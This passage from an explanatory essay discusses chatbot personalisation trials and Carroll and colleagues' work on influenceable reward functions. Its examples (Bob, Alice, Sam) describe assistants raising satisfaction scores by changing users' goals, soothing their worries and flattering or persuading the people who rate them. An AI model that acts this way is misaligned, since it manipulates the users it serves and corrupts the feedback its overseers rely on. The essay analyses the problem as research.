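| Overall self-disclosure, as people reported it | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Comfort asking a human expert for advice, afterwards | Not significant | 0.29* |
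| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, afterwards | −0.23* | −0.16* |
| Regret about sharing information or about decisions | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Finding the chatbot creepy | −0.11 | −0.04 |

Only one significant result in the table, the one about human experts, comes from the analyses that the researchers planned in advance and corrected for multiple tests. The first-day results are probably too large to be due to chance, but their cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot already seems to know them, but that can't explain the memory group's reluctance, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. That chatbot had the same instructions to personalise as the survey group's, and the researchers acknowledge that these instructions may be the cause. Over the five days, the survey group closed about half of its gap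 with the control group.

People also told the memory chatbot more, sharing an average of 3.34 personal details per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the control group. This difference narrowly missed significance (*d* = 0.25), but the number of details grew faster in the memory group. Those participants didn't report more intimate conversations, so they may not have noticed that they were sharing more. An assistant that draws out more details has more material for its picture of the user, whether or not that picture is right.

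After the trial, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. The control and memory groups became less comfortable asking people, but the survey group stayed as comfortable as before with friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, but they didn't test this explanation.

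Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the changes over time may have come partly from thinking about relationships every day, or from getting used to the study. The trial was also planned to be large enough to detect differences of about 0.3, so it could easily have missed smaller ones that would matter if they built up over a year.

More importantly, the trial didn't measure whether anyone's goals changed. One task was to write a "blueprint" for a future relationship, based on what the participant valued most. Asking participants to write it again at the end would have shown whether the personalised groups had moved towards the chatbot's description of them. The chatbots were also told not to speculate about participants beyond the information provided, so the trial provides little evidence about an assistant that guesses. It lasted only five days and used assigned topics, so it can't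 show what happens when an assistant can read someone's email and advises them for years on work, money and family.

### Succeeding by changing the goal

This influence can follow from how developers define success, even if nobody intends it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Each day of conspiracy theories scores −100 by Bob's original wants and +100 by his new ones. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0.

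| Whose wants count over three days | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's wants on each day | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob's wants at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's wants at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A system that maximises the sum of Bob's daily satisfaction will convert him if it plans at least three days ahead. In general, if changing someone lowers their satisfaction by *c* at first and raises it by *g* on every later day, the change increases their total satisfaction after more than *c*/*g* later days. The system only has to learn that Bob is easier to please after he converts, and it can do so without any goal for what he believes.

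The total score can be written as

Σ *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the situation at time *t*, *a*ₜ is what the system does, and *R*_θ is how much a person in state of mind *θ* likes it. When *θ* can change, someone has to decide which *θ* counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a drawback in every one.

| Standard | Whose wants count | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people into someone easier to satisfy |
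| Final | The person's at the end | Any influence succeeds if the person ends up approving |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out helping people to improve on that path, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
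| Myopic | The person's right now, with no planning ahead | Limits what the system can do, and clickbait still wins because its costs come later |
| Privileged | One set that someone has declared correct | Someone has to decide what is correct |
| Unambiguous benefit | All the sets the person could come to have, each of which must be at least as well served as by an inactive system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

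An assistant judged by its user's initial wants gains nothing by changing them, but it may keep serving those wants when they are bad for the user. A therapy chatbot that learned Charlie's preferences while he approved of his own unhealthy thinking would go on encouraging it. Initial wants can also lead to changes that the person hates. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant pushes him to become one, and he finds that he can't stand the life, yet by his original standard the assistant should keep him at it.

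These examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often real assistants fail this way. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual method of training language models resembles the "final" standard, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. A personal assistant that learned from answers to "Are you happy with how this month went?" would have the same incentive to flatter or persuade its user, over a longer period.

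### Influence a person would welcome

The numbers in the table could stay exactly the same if the example were about swimming lessons instead of conspiracy theories. Bob might dread the first lesson, come to love swimming, and be grateful to the assistant that nagged him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that looks desirable, so an assistant can't identify bad influence from satisfaction scores alone.

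People often seek out this kind of change. A good coach or therapist expects their work to change how clients see their goals. When the assistant interviewed our user about her Tuesdays, she began by asking for free afternoons and ended up wanting the walk home from school. Sapkota and colleagues argue that a system limited to goals people can already state would miss those they haven't put into words or recognised. They want the system to propose such goals and the user to make the final decision.

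It matters how a user's goals change. Suppose Sam asks the assistant to help him decide what he wants from his career. The assistant asks what he has enjoyed and what he would regret not trying, and he decides to aim for promotion. He requested the conversation, knew its purpose, and could have reached another answer. Six months of conference recommendations might lead him to the same senior post, but he never asked for them to shape his ambitions and wouldn't know that they were based on an assumption about accountants.

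One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the user would keep the new goal after an honest explanation of how the assistant influenced it. Sam would probably keep his if the assistant said, "I asked about regrets because people often overlook them." He might reconsider if it said, "I've been recommending conferences because I assumed you wanted a promotion." The test is imperfect, since Sam could hear the second explanation and still be glad of the conferences.

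An assistant could also ask people beforehand how they are willing to be influenced. Sam might welcome pressure to practise the bass but not to change jobs. The model of Bob cannot directly represent such a preference, because it scores the system's actions but not the change from one set of wants to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Whether later approval is enough

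One possible test for any change in a person's goals is whether they are glad of it afterwards. Someone who has taken up regular swimming knows more about what it is like than they did before they started. This test also lets the person judge their own life, instead of a developer who thinks swimming is good for people. If only a person's original wants counted, much good teaching and therapy would look like failure.

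One problem with relying on a user's later approval is that an assistant that changes the user's goals can also produce approval of the change. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it finds that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt, sincerely happy with the assistant. If her later approval is the test, the assistant did nothing wrong, even though the Alice who made the original request would be horrified.

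Users can also approve too easily. People defended photographs they hadn't chosen, and they tend to accept descriptions of themselves that would fit almost anyone (the Barnum effect). Users who disliked how an assistant was changing them may have stopped using it, so a survey of current users would leave them out.

Given these objections, Sam's later approval shouldn't be enough to justify a change in his goals, but it still makes sense to require it. If he regrets the change, that counts heavily against the assistant, since he reached that view despite its influence. If he is glad, the assistant needs other evidence, such as whether he asked for help with the decision and whether the goal lasts when the assistant stops promoting it.

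The assistant could collect some of that evidence before Sam applies for the senior post. It could stop using its career notes for a month, which would give a rough idea of what he wants without its encouragement. It could also quote what he said in March, with the date. If he had written "I've never wanted to manage people", he might be able to explain what has changed since. If he can only repeat the assistant's reasons, he may want to talk to someone else before he applies.
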